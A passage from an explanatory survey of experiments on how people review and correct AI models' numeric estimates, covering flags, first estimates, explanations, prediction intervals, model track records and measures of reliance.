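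A flag is easy to add, and it works without extra work from the reviewer on ordinary cases. But the researchers flagged only apartments that the model had overpriced. A real program would flag unusual cases, and the model will be about right on many of those. Since participants never saw a flag on a good estimate, the experiment doesn't show how many good estimates people would spoil because of a flag.

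The wording could reduce that risk. The screen could show how many similar cases the model had learned from, for example "3 of 2,000 past sales had more bathrooms than bedrooms", instead of urging the reviewer to take care. A reviewer would then know why the estimate may be unreliable without feeling expected to change it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect outliers, which would also catch combinations that nobody had thought of. Either way, the organisation has to set the threshold so that flags stay rare, because people who see one on every third case will probably stop reading them.

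### Prefilled, beside the case, or after a first estimate

Green and Chen (2019) tested timing more directly in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They asked 1,156 people to estimate the chance that a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date, and 732 people to estimate the chance that a borrower would default. The participants were members of the public, not judges or loan officers. Each judged 40 real past cases, choosing a probability from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten.

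A single case doesn't reveal the true probability of an event, because the event either happens or doesn't. The researchers therefore scored each answer as 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Somebody who puts a borrower's risk of default at 20 per cent scores 0.96 if the borrower repays and 0.36 if the borrower defaults. The table gives each display's gain, which is the share of the gap in average score between unaided people and the model that the display closed.

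| What participants saw | Gain, defendants | Gain, borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| The case only | 0 | 0 |
| The model's score beside the case | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| The score already filled in as the answer | No significant difference from the score beside the case | Same |
| The score and a list of the facts that raised or lowered it | No significant difference from the score beside the case | Same |
| The score beside the case, then the real outcome after each answer | 0.01 | 0.33 |
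| The case only, then the score and a chance to revise | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Nothing: the model's score counts | 1 | 1 |

Asking for a first estimate helped most in both settings, but its advantage over simply showing the model's score was small. The average score was 0.782 against 0.774 for defendants and 0.813 against 0.802 for borrowers, about the gain a 1 per cent better model would have achieved. The two p-values, 0.041 and 0.019, are weak evidence on their own, but the agreement between two different tasks makes the result more credible. No display did as well as using the model's score unchanged.

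Filling in the score as the default answer made no measurable difference. In Zurich, too, participants with prefilled estimates changed most of them rather than clicking through. Prefilling may matter more to a clerk on the three-hundredth file of the day than to a volunteer on the fortieth. Even when people aren't tired, the organisation can't tell whether someone who left a prefilled estimate unchanged considered it and agreed or never looked.

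Showing participants the outcome of each case worked badly, although the previous section recommended feedback. Those who saw outcomes began to give more extreme answers. When judging defendants, 43 per cent of these participants matched the model's score on the first case, but only about 26 per cent did on average after that. When a defendant is rearrested, the right answer can seem to have been 100 per cent, even if 30 per cent was a sensible estimate. A sales forecaster can learn from a single outcome because it shows how many units the forecast missed by, but someone who estimates probabilities needs feedback on groups of cases, such as how many of the last hundred people they put at 30 per cent went on to default.

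### Why a first estimate helps, and what it stops being

In Green and Chen's experiment, people who estimated first did better than unaided people even before they saw the model's score for that case. Their first estimates for borrowers scored 0.799 on average, against 0.757 for people who never saw the model's scores, and revising raised the average to 0.813. Three quarters of the improvement therefore came before the revision, compared with about two thirds for defendants. Seeing the model's scores on earlier cases had evidently taught people how to weigh the facts.

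Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same effect in a pilot study. Participants priced one apartment, saw the model's estimate, revised their price, and moved on to the next. Those who could see the two-input formula soon gave first prices close to the estimates they had not yet seen, presumably because they had learned that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom. The researchers wanted independent first prices, so in the final experiment they collected all of them before mentioning the model.

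An organisation that runs the same process every day can't do that. Its staff will learn the model's patterns, so their first estimates will become more accurate but less independent. A person's estimate deserves weight only if its errors differ from the model's, and staff who have learned from the model how to price bathrooms will overprice the three-bathroom apartment on their own. This matters little if the first estimate is meant for training, but if it is meant as a check, the check will weaken over the months even though measured accuracy may improve.

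Estimating first also reduced a racial bias, which may matter more than accuracy when the estimate concerns a person. Participants could see each defendant's race, which the model did not use. When they saw the score alongside the case, they went above it for black defendants and below it for white ones, a gap of 2.3 percentage points on average. When they estimated first, the gap was 0.6 points. Green and Chen also report that the score raised estimates more strongly for black defendants than for white ones, and that this difference was more than 80 per cent smaller when participants estimated first. That comparison is less secure, because they measured the score's influence against each person's own first estimate in the group that estimated first, and against the average of other people's estimates in the other groups. Participants did not reliably follow accurate scores more closely than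 inaccurate ones in any group, including the one that estimated first.

### What newer work finds about order

Studies from 2026 consistently found that a number influences people's estimates more when they see it before the facts. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), one group saw a number (the anchor), read the background and then estimated a quantity, while another group read the background before seeing the anchor. On average, the estimates of those who saw the anchor first were 51 per cent of the way from the anchor to the true value, compared with 68 per cent for those who saw it last. These anchors were not a model's estimates, so ideally people would have ignored them. A model's estimate deserves some weight, and people may give it too little if they see it late.

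*First Impressions* (2026) found a similar effect with language-model text. AI summaries of product reviews swayed people more when they came before the customers' own reviews than after them. The customers' reviews had the same influence in either position.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest newer evidence on numeric estimates by professionals. In the study, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved accuracy overall. Its estimate counted for almost as much in the final number as the expert's own estimate from two weeks before, and for more when time was short. In about 7 per cent of consultations, an expert who had been right the first time gave a wrong answer after seeing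 a wrong AI estimate.

Rosbach and colleagues treat the near-equal weights as evidence of anchoring bias. But a sensible person would give roughly equal weight to advice as good as their own judgement, so the weights alone don't show that anything went wrong. The 7 per cent is also hard to interpret, because no group repeated the task without AI. Experts who judge the same image twice will give different numbers, so some who were right in the first round would have been wrong in the second even without AI. The finding about time pressure is more useful in practice. If staff look at the case properly only when they have time, an estimate that appears first will in effect decide the rushed cases.

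### Explaining a numeric estimate

The formula in the apartment experiments was one kind of explanation, and a poor one for people who dislike multiplication. Later experiments on prices and demand have tried other kinds, with mixed results.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) describes an online experiment in which 236 people estimated Dutch house prices with a model's help. A control group saw only the model's estimate. A second group also saw a score for how much each feature had contributed to it. The other two groups saw counterfactuals, which describe how the house would have to differ for the model's estimate to be €50,000 lower. One group got a single example, such as a living area of exactly 96 square metres, and the other got a range, such as 90 to 102 (these living areas are invented).

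Only the group with ranges had significantly smaller errors than the control group. It also chose the model's estimate over its own more often in a later round, which was a good choice because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But the difference in choices disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts. No explanation made people better at predicting the model's estimate for a new house. Feature scores and single examples had effects in the same direction as ranges, and the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly, so Röber and colleagues overstate the result when they call ranges clearly superior. The experiment supports trying ranges but gives little reason to expect that people who see them understand the model.

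*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) explains a model's price estimate the way estate agents explain prices, by comparison with similar properties. It starts from a similar house with a known price and changes one attribute at a time until it matches the house in question, showing the model's price at every step. For the three-bathroom apartment, it might start with the one-bathroom apartment that sold for $849,000. Reducing the size to 726 square feet would lower the price by $24,000, and adding two bathrooms would raise it by $700,000. No one has tested this on that apartment, but it would show the absurd increase for bathrooms as a separate step, whereas the formula spreads it over a sum.

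The 330 participants estimated house prices or salaries. Those with step-by-step comparisons made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges for the true value than those who saw only similar cases, a straight-line trend through them, or a single adjustment for all the differences at once. All four groups had some explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that step-by-step comparisons are better than an estimate with no explanation. The researchers also interviewed five property professionals, who liked the format because it resembled their own work, though one objected that the intermediate houses in the comparisons don't exist and so have no market price.

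Explanations might matter more when the model makes mistakes that people can spot with common sense. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, created such a model by fitting it to too little data, so that it forecast more bike rentals in strong wind. Their 42 participants saw graphs of how each fact changed the forecast and practised on 16 cases, seeing the true number after each. The model was badly wrong on half of these cases. On new cases, participants' forecasts were off by 99 bikes on average, and the model's by 121. A chat assistant that answered questions about the graphs was no more useful than a page of written answers.

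This is one of the few experiments in which people given an explanation made more accurate numerical estimates than the model. But all 42 people had the graphs, so their advantage may have come from the practice and feedback, and the model was deliberately poor. With a better model and no such practice, Bohlen and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from similar graphs.

### Explanations that raise confidence

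Outside numeric estimation, newer studies often find that explanations change how people feel about the output or how often they follow it, without making people more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who read a neutral written explanation followed the AI's predictions more often than people who saw only the prediction, but they were not right more often.

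In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles and recorded their answers before any help, after they saw the AI's answer, and after they saw an explanation of it. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after people saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation. On verbal logic questions, by contrast, participants who read a language model's explanation got 72.5 per cent right, against 48.5 per cent for those who saw only the AI's answer. The AI itself got 60 per cent right. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

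Readers can check a verbal argument by following it, but a description of a visual pattern still leaves them to solve the puzzle. Explanations of numeric estimates probably fall between these two. People can use ordinary knowledge to judge a claim like "The model added $700,000 for two extra bathrooms", but a list that ranks bathrooms as the most important feature doesn't give them an amount to question.

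*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, October 2026) looked at whether giving people something to inspect helps them delegate sensibly to multimodal AI, meaning systems that work with images or video as well as text. In the study, 56 students watched short videos and judged an AI's answers to questions about them. Half also got an editable graph of the people, objects and actions that the answer referred to. After each answer, students rated their trust and said whether, for a similar task, they would reject the AI's help, use it and check it, or delegate fully. Those with the graph were more willing to delegate, but their willingness did not match their trust any better (the odds of a mismatch were 1.33 times as high, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.55 to 3.23).

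The groups were small and uneven, and participants only stated an intention. The measure of mismatch is also odd, because it counts every answer after which a participant trusted the AI highly but did not fully delegate. These made up 172 of the 175 mismatches, and in 146 of them the participant chose to use the AI's help and check it, which most offices would consider good practice. The safest reading is that the graph made people more willing to delegate the task, with no sign that it made them better at deciding when to do so. This is discouraging for anyone who plans to justify an explanation screen on the ground that it improves oversight.

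### What each choice costs

Requiring a first estimate takes the most time, since people have to work out every case before they see the model's estimate, which may settle it in seconds. Most of Green and Chen's participants said they enjoyed the task, but they did 40 cases once, for pay. Staff who have to price every file themselves and then see a model produce nearly the same number are likely to find it pointless, and may start typing anything that makes the model's estimate appear. The record of first estimates would then be worthless, and people might not notice.

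Explanations seem to add little time by comparison. In the Dutch house-price experiment, the groups with explanations took 69 to 100 seconds longer than the control group over the whole session, or about two seconds for each case in which an explanation appeared. The difference could be due to chance. Its small size may also mean that people hardly read the explanations.

The larger problem is overload. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, errors fell when participants had two similar houses instead of one, and rose again between three houses and four. Some people in an earlier round of testing called the full table overwhelming and kept most of it folded away. One felt too lazy to open it after a few cases had convinced them that the adjustments were sound. This is efficient if the later cases resemble the first ones, but it would miss the three-bathroom apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and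 colleagues suggest hiding the formula until somebody asks for it. They did not test this, but it fits their results, and it leaves room on the screen for a flag that marks cases where the formula is worth opening.

People also cling to their first estimates. In the puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42 per cent. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30 per cent of the way towards numerical advice. Suppose a person's errors have a spread of 28 percentiles, the errors of the model from the earlier calculation have a spread of 20, and the correlation between the two is 0.5. Moving 30 per cent of the way towards the model's estimate then gives a spread of 23.2, which is better than the person's 28 alone but worse than the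 20 from accepting the estimate. Kotzian and colleagues found little aversion to an AI forecast among people who had made no forecast themselves, so asking people for their own forecast first may create an attachment that later makes them resist the AI's.

The net effect was still positive in Green and Chen's experiment, where people learned from the model as they went. It could easily be negative for confident staff who see only the facts that the model uses. Asking people for their own estimate first makes most sense where they know things the model doesn't, because seeing the model's number early might stop them from raising those things. It also makes sense where unequal treatment is a worry. Elsewhere, an organisation could ask for a first estimate on a random tenth of cases, which would keep people in practice with much less work. On the rest, it could show the bare estimate beside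 the case, with a flag when the case is rare.

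## Showing how uncertain the estimate is and how the model has done

From a flag, a reviewer learns that a case is unusual, but not how far off the estimate might be. A designer can put that information beside the number in several forms. Take the student from the start, whose estimate is 58:

| What the screen adds to the 58 | What the reviewer can learn |
|---|---|
| "The model misses by 17.5 percentiles on average" | How good the model is across all students |
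| "Likely range: 28 to 88" | How far off this estimate could plausibly be, provided the range differs between students |
| A curve of likely values from 0 to 100 | The same, and whether the likely values form one cluster or two |
| "On 60 past students like this one, the model missed by 25 on average and was usually too low" | Where the model has done badly, and in which direction |

Suppose the reviewer has 20 students to get through and time to look closely at three. The average error of 17.5 appears beside all 20 estimates, so it can't help the reviewer choose. But if two students both have an estimate of 58, one estimate may be much more reliable than the other. The model might have learned from thousands of students like one of them, and miss by 12 on average for that group. The other student might come from the poorest fifth of families and plan to get a doctorate, a rare combination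 for which the model misses by 30 on average.

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true value a stated share of the time, such as 80 per cent. If the interval for every student is the estimate plus or minus 30, both students get 28 to 88, and the reviewer learns nothing beyond the model's average error. If the width is based on the model's errors on similar students, the first student gets about 10 to 100 and the second about 39 to 77, so the reviewer can see that the first student's estimate is less certain and open that file.

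Confidence intervals look the same on a screen as prediction intervals but measure something different. *pintervals* (2026), a paper on software for building prediction intervals, explains that a confidence interval describes uncertainty about the model's parameters, while a prediction interval describes uncertainty about the next outcome. A model trained on thousands of students may estimate that the average percentile of students with these nine facts is between 56 and 60, although individual students with the same facts score anywhere from 28 to 88. A designer who displays the narrow range makes a mediocre estimate look almost exact.

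### How a conformal interval works

Conformal prediction is a popular way to build prediction intervals because it works with any model and doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version, which has five steps for a numeric estimate. The numbers here are invented.

1. Set aside past students whose percentiles are known and whom nobody used to fit the model. Here there are 19.
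2. Have the model estimate each one, and record the size of each miss.
3. Sort the misses: 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12, 13, 15, 17, 19, 21, 23, 26, 30, 33, 38, 49. They average 17.5.
4. Multiply the coverage you want by one more than the number of students, rounding up. For 80 per cent, 0.8 × 20 = 16, and the sixteenth miss is 30.
5. Add 30 to each new estimate and subtract 30 from it. An estimate of 58 gives 28 to 88.

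This works because a new student's miss is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with the other 19, so it lands in the lowest 16 places 80 per cent of the time. The new student must come from the same mix as the old ones. If the test changes, or the model starts scoring students from another country, the 80 per cent no longer holds. The number of past students also limits the possible coverage. A 99 per cent interval would have to be infinitely wide, because its width depends on the twentieth miss and there are only 19.

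The 80 per cent is an average over many new students and many possible sets of past students. With only 19 past students, an organisation's actual coverage will typically be about 9 points above or below 80. With 1,999, it will be within about 1 point.

The 80 per cent is an average over all students, so the chance that this particular student falls between 28 and 88 may be higher or lower. Suppose half of all students are typical and half are unusual, and that a range of plus or minus 30 contains the true percentile for 95 per cent of typical students and 65 per cent of unusual ones. Average coverage is then 80 per cent, as intended, but a reviewer who reads "80 per cent" beside an unusual student will be overconfident. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers make the same mistake by describing such intervals as "personalized". Without assumptions about how outcomes are distributed,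 no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case. An analyst can get closer by calculating the range separately for each group, if each has enough past students.

The guarantee also doesn't account for information that the reviewer has and the model lacks. Among students who have won a maths competition, far fewer than 80 per cent may fall inside their ranges, so a teacher who knows about a student's win shouldn't treat 88 as a ceiling.

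To make the width of the range vary between cases, the analyst gives each case a difficulty score, such as the size of the error that a second model predicts for it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a paper on predicting AI models' scores on tests they have not taken, divides each past error by its case's difficulty score and sorts the resulting ratios. It then takes a ratio near the top of the list and multiplies it by the new case's difficulty score. If the ratio is 1.6, a student with a difficulty score of 12 gets a range of plus or minus 19, and one with a score of 30 gets plus or minus 48. One of the paper's difficulty scores depends on whether several plausible models agree about a case. Lee and colleagues argue that disagreement between equally accurate models makes admissions scores arbitrary. In a difficulty score, that disagreement is useful because it identifies the estimates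 that depend on which model the organisation happened to choose.

Whatever method produces the intervals, somebody should compare their stated coverage with real outcomes before reviewers see them. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), a study of forecasts of experimental results, intervals meant to contain 80 per cent of outcomes contained only 45.8 to 53.5 per cent. Widening the intervals doesn't necessarily fix this. In another of the paper's tests, average width doubled from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points while coverage rose only from 59.2 to 61.3 per cent, presumably because much of the extra width went to cases that didn't need it.

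### What people do with a range

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) found that, in all but one of 12 studies, people were more likely to choose a forecast over their own prediction when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Advisers often fear the opposite, that admitting uncertainty will put people off. The 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted sports results, made their own prediction and then saw a forecast, usually from a statistical model. For an American football game, some saw only the best guess, such as 45 total points, while others also read that there was a 75 per cent chance of a total between 30 and 60.

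The result should reassure anyone worried about uptake, but it is less useful to a reviewer. Within each sports study the intervals had the same width for every game, so nobody could use them to decide which forecast to doubt. The effect also didn't depend on the quality of the advice, so an interval can apparently make a forecaster look competent whether or not the forecast is good.

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, varied the width of the model's range from case to case. In their first experiment, 80 people priced 12 American houses, saw the model's range for each, and could then revise their prices. The narrowest ranges ran 3 per cent either side of the midpoint and the widest 90 per cent. When a person's first price lay outside the range, the weight of advice, measured towards the midpoint, fell from about 0.87 for the narrowest ranges to between 0.4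 and 0.6 for the widest. When the first price lay inside, the weight was about 0.3 at almost any width. People seem to have used the range mainly to check their own price, moving only part of the way towards the midpoint if it fell inside. A wide range is a poor check, since nearly any guess would fall inside it.

Whether people should rely less on an estimate with a wide range depends on why the range is wide. Prices may vary for reasons that the data don't show, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. Or the model may have been trained on too few similar houses, which is epistemic uncertainty. In the earlier example, the model's errors have a spread of 20 and the person's have a spread of 28. If the errors are independent, the person's estimate should get a weight of 0.34. If this kind of house is unpredictable for everybody, both spreads might double, and the weight would stay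 at 0.34. If the model was trained on few such houses but the person knows the street, only the model's spread might double, and the weight on the person's estimate would rise to 0.67.

Participants did not draw this distinction. Holstein and colleagues told half of them that the ranges reflected variation in the data and the other half that they reflected gaps in the model's knowledge, and made sure they understood the term. Wider ranges reduced reliance in both groups, and the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.08). In a second experiment, with 80 people and 16 apartments, average reliance was 0.45 when people saw separate ratings for the two kinds of uncertainty and 0.48 when they saw only the range. When both kinds were rated "very high", the median participant ignored the advice. These results describe how far people moved toward the advice, not how accurate they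 became. Because everyone saw a range, the experiments also can't show what a range adds to a bare estimate.

The evidence on whether showing uncertainty improves accuracy is mixed. Holstein and colleagues cite one paper in which uncertainty information improved performance in three experiments, and another in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's real reliability without significantly improving their performance. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Time Series Forecasts*, Leffrang and Müller (2025) compared a forecast alone, a forecast with a 95 per cent prediction interval, and an ensemble plot, which draws many possible future lines. They report a U-shaped relation between the display and performance in their experiment with 239 people, and they recommend the interval. This suggests that some information about uncertainty helped and that the more complex ensemble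 plot did not help more.

### Reading the picture

Leaving uncertainty off the screen can mislead people. In *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) tested six formats for inflation forecasts on 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. When the forecast was a bare line, half of the public correctly answered that they couldn't tell how uncertain it was, and the other half thought there was little uncertainty. Fan charts, which surround the line with shaded bands for 70 and 90 per cent of likely outcomes, best conveyed both the forecast and the uncertainty around it. The public found them harder to read than the bare line (4.1 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale), but about 80 per cent could pick out the most likely value in any format.

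Picking out the most uncertain estimates can be hard, even when a display shows the uncertainty. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a prototype that forecast care demand and staff absences, with a shaded area around each forecast and a note explaining that a wider area meant more uncertainty. Participants did worst when asked to find the most and least uncertain days, which is what a reviewer needs the display for. It would be safer for the software to identify the most uncertain estimates itself, by sorting the list by the width of the shaded area or marking the widest few.

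A curve or a set of separate lines is useful when the likely values don't form a single cluster. Suppose a shop will sell about 100 units if a rival stays open and about 160 if it closes, and both are equally likely. The average forecast is 130, which will almost certainly be wrong, and an interval from 90 to 170 hides the two peaks. A reviewer who can see both peaks knows to find out whether the rival is closing. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (2026), a study of displays for climate forecasts, tests whether separate lines convey such shapes better. Its hypothesis is that readers will take an interval to mean one central peak.

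### When the warning falls on the wrong cases

A range or a warning helps direct attention only if it picks out the estimates that are actually worse. The clearest evidence comes from classification and question answering, where a model can signal uncertainty by giving a second answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took 191 questions on which OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed 46 people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the 122 questions they analysed, people's accuracy rose with the display from 43.5 to 60.9 per cent when the model's main answer was right. When it was wrong, accuracy went from 19.3 to 24.6 per cent, a difference that chance could explain.

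People took the model's suggestion in 77 per cent of the cases where it was right and 61 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, and some of it surely was, since people tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second. But when the model was wrong, people who rejected its suggestion were right only 28.9 per cent of the time, against 22.0 per cent for those who took it (presumably because the second answer was sometimes correct). Most people had no better answer to give, much like the participants in Zurich who couldn't spot the model's large errors.

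*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows how much depends on which answers carry a warning. In another classification task, 210 participants judged whether an AI partner had picked the puzzle piece that somebody had described to it. When they saw the AI's ordinary messages, they accepted 78 per cent of its wrong picks. When the researchers added a precise description of each piece, and an expression of doubt on the picks they knew to be wrong, participants accepted 36 per cent of the wrong picks and still accepted 74 per cent of the right ones.

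No working system can identify which of its answers are wrong. When the researchers used the AI's own uncertainty to choose which picks to flag, the warnings could do more harm than good, because that uncertainty separated right picks from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. An organisation can do a similar check on numeric estimates by using past cases to see whether the model's errors are clearly larger where its intervals are widest. If they aren't, reviewers are better off without the intervals.

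### Watching the model succeed and fail

A reviewer can also judge a model by how accurate its estimates turn out to be. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that seeing a model make errors caused algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on the model.

Part of the trouble is that a few cases can mislead. In the student task, the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and those of people who chose to forecast alone were off by 24.5. If both sets of errors follow bell curves, the person's forecast will still be closer for about 40 per cent of students. The person will have the lower average error about one time in six over ten students, and about one time in a thousand over 100 students. Somebody who follows only ten forecasts can therefore wrongly but honestly conclude that the person forecasts better. This can't be the whole explanation, because people in the 2015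 experiments who had seen the model forecast better also turned against it.

Numeric estimates have a further disadvantage because they are almost never exactly right. If a screen shows each estimate beside the outcome, a model that estimates percentiles will have an error in nearly every row, while a model that sorts pictures with 90% accuracy will have one in only a tenth of them. This matters if, as Dietvorst later suggested, people care more about being exactly right than about keeping their expected error small.

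*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how people's beliefs about an AI changed as they watched it perform, and when they delegated to it, though not for numeric estimates. The 240 participants did ten rounds each of checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures. In each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. They then stated how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in themselves. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 30 per cent for grammar, 60 per cent for trips and 90 per cent for pictures.

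Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as they should have. Suppose someone believes the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen it get 7 out of 10 answers right. If they then see it get 3 out of 10 right, they have in effect seen 10 right answers out of 20, so they should now believe 50 per cent. A typical participant would stop at about 60. Beliefs also carried over between unrelated tasks. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task raised the starting belief for the next by about 3 points.

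These beliefs affected whether people delegated. The researchers estimated that a 10-point increase in belief in the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about a fifth, while a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about a seventh. A confident expert and a hesitant beginner may therefore make different choices after seeing the same track record.

The slow updating and the sharp reaction reported in 2015 may both hold, though they seem to contradict each other. When people choose between a model and themselves, a small drop in their belief in the model is enough to change the choice if they had rated the two about equally. The experiments also used different tasks.

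The accuracy people observe in a model seems to influence them more than the confidence it reports. Poelitz and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model's stated confidence changed people's beliefs about whether its answers were correct, but its observed accuracy had the stronger effect on whether they accepted them. People can also overvalue a model. *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports two stock-forecasting experiments in which participants were willing to pay the most for an algorithm's advice, although it forecast no better than the alternatives and the benefit did not cover what they paid.

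How precisely to state a model's accuracy is still an open question. *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, a trial registered to run from August to December 2026, will ask people to estimate the calories in photographed meals with an AI system's help. Some will read that the system is accurate in 80 of 100 cases, some will read that it is accurate in 65 to 95 of 100, and some will read nothing about its accuracy.

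### Whether to hide the errors

If designers hide the model's errors from staff, more staff will use it, but they will have no way to learn where it goes wrong or in which direction, so they can't correct it. For example, a planner who doesn't know that the forecasts run low every December won't know to raise them.

If staff have to use the model, hiding its errors gains nothing, because they will use it anyway. The temptation to hide errors is strongest when staff can refuse the model but know nothing that it doesn't, since their corrections then add little. Even then, the organisation can persuade most of them to use the model by allowing small changes, without hiding anything. When staff do have knowledge of their own, hiding the model's errors wastes it. Concealment is also unlikely to last where outcomes become public, as sales figures do within days.

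The Bank of England paper suggests that people move away from a forecast less after an error if they have seen its uncertainty beforehand. In its second part, 1,600 British participants predicted inflation after seeing either a bare central-bank forecast or a fan chart, and then learned that the forecast had been wrong. At first, those who saw the bare forecast made predictions slightly closer to it. After the error, expectations moved sharply away from the bank's forecast, especially when inflation had drifted further from its target, but much less among people who had seen the fan chart. McMahon and colleagues compare the chart to an insurance policy. The participants were forming their own expectations, not reviewing estimates one by one, so the result may not carry over in full. It still suggests showing ranges from the start, before the first large error.

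Showing people the outcome of each case made them worse at estimating probabilities in Green and Chen's experiment, and the arithmetic above gives a reason to avoid showing short runs of numeric estimates too. A summary of the model's last hundred or more cases is steadier. It could report how many outcomes fell within their ranges, so that staff can see that some misses are normal. Where staff make first estimates on some cases, it could also compare their average error on those cases with the model's. The nurse-scheduling prototype has a simple version, a view that compares last month's forecasts with actual demand.

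The most useful way to help reviewers correct estimates is to break the model's record down by type of case. An average error of 17.5 could come from a model that misses by 15 on three quarters of students and by 25 on the rest. If reviewers know which students make up that quarter, and that the model's estimates for them tend to be too low, they can spend their time there and leave the other estimates alone.

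## Measuring reliance and correction

An organisation that shows reviewers where a model tends to fail still has to check whether they correct its estimates in those cases. Most measures record how often people accept a model's estimates, or how far they move towards them. A reviewer can appear to rely on the model sensibly by all of these measures and still leave its worst estimate almost unchanged. In the invented example below, a reviewer estimates five students' percentiles, sees the model's estimate for each, and then gives a final number.

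| Student | True percentile | First estimate | Model | Final estimate | Error of first | Error of model | Error of final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 54 | 48 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 66 | 58 | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 30 | 42 | 62 | 57 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 75 | 75 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 55 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | | | | | 15.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 |

The model's estimates are close for A, B and D but off by 32 percentiles for C. For E, the reviewer and the model happen to give the same number.

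### Who uses the model, and how often they change it

The simplest measure is uptake:

uptake = people who choose the model ÷ people who could refuse it

Uptake cannot be calculated from the five students, because they all come from one reviewer who had already accepted the model. It also leaves out what people do after they accept a model, so in the pricing experiment it did not show that the algorithm had failed to raise profits.

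Even the count of people who chose the model can be ambiguous. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people on a university course played a city manager forecasting quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. In ten of the rounds, they could see a number labelled as a personal AI assistant's advice only by typing a code before time ran out. In the two hardest rounds, they tried 42.0 per cent of the time and succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time, and either figure could count as uptake.

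In the two rounds with the shortest code, participants saw the advice about half the time on average, but most did the same thing in both rounds. Twenty-nine people saw it both times, 28 never saw it and only 12 saw it once. If everyone had been equally likely to look each time, about 34 would have seen it once.

Once people are using the model, an organisation can count how often they alter its estimates:

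rate of change = cases where the final estimate differs from the model's ÷ all cases

The reviewer changed three of the five estimates, or 60 per cent. Studies of classification often use two related figures, which Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the advice, which is two in five here. The switch fraction is the share of first answers that people change after seeing the advice, which is four in five here. The review notes that neither figure depends on whether the advice was good.

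Reliance is harder to measure for numbers than for categories, because someone who rounds the model's 61 to 60 has technically changed it. The result can depend on the cut-off for what counts as reliance. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar, showed them a language model's advice, and let them answer again. People relied on the advice in 79.7 per cent of cases if any movement towards it counts, 60.7 per cent if only moving more than halfway counts, and 32.7 per cent if only adopting the number almost exactly counts.

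### Deviation and weight of advice

Measuring distances avoids the cut-off. Deviation is the gap between the two numbers that matter to the organisation:

deviation = |final estimate − model's estimate|

The reviewer's final estimates deviate from the model's by 6, 8, 5, 0 and 0 percentiles for the five students, an average of 3.8. Calculating this deviation doesn't require the reviewer's first estimate, so an organisation can use it in any arrangement where people may change the model's number. But it doesn't distinguish between D, where the reviewer moved 15 percentiles to match the model, and E, where the reviewer already agreed with it. The largest deviation was on B, where the model was almost right.

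Weight of advice uses the first estimate to separate following the model from agreeing with it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

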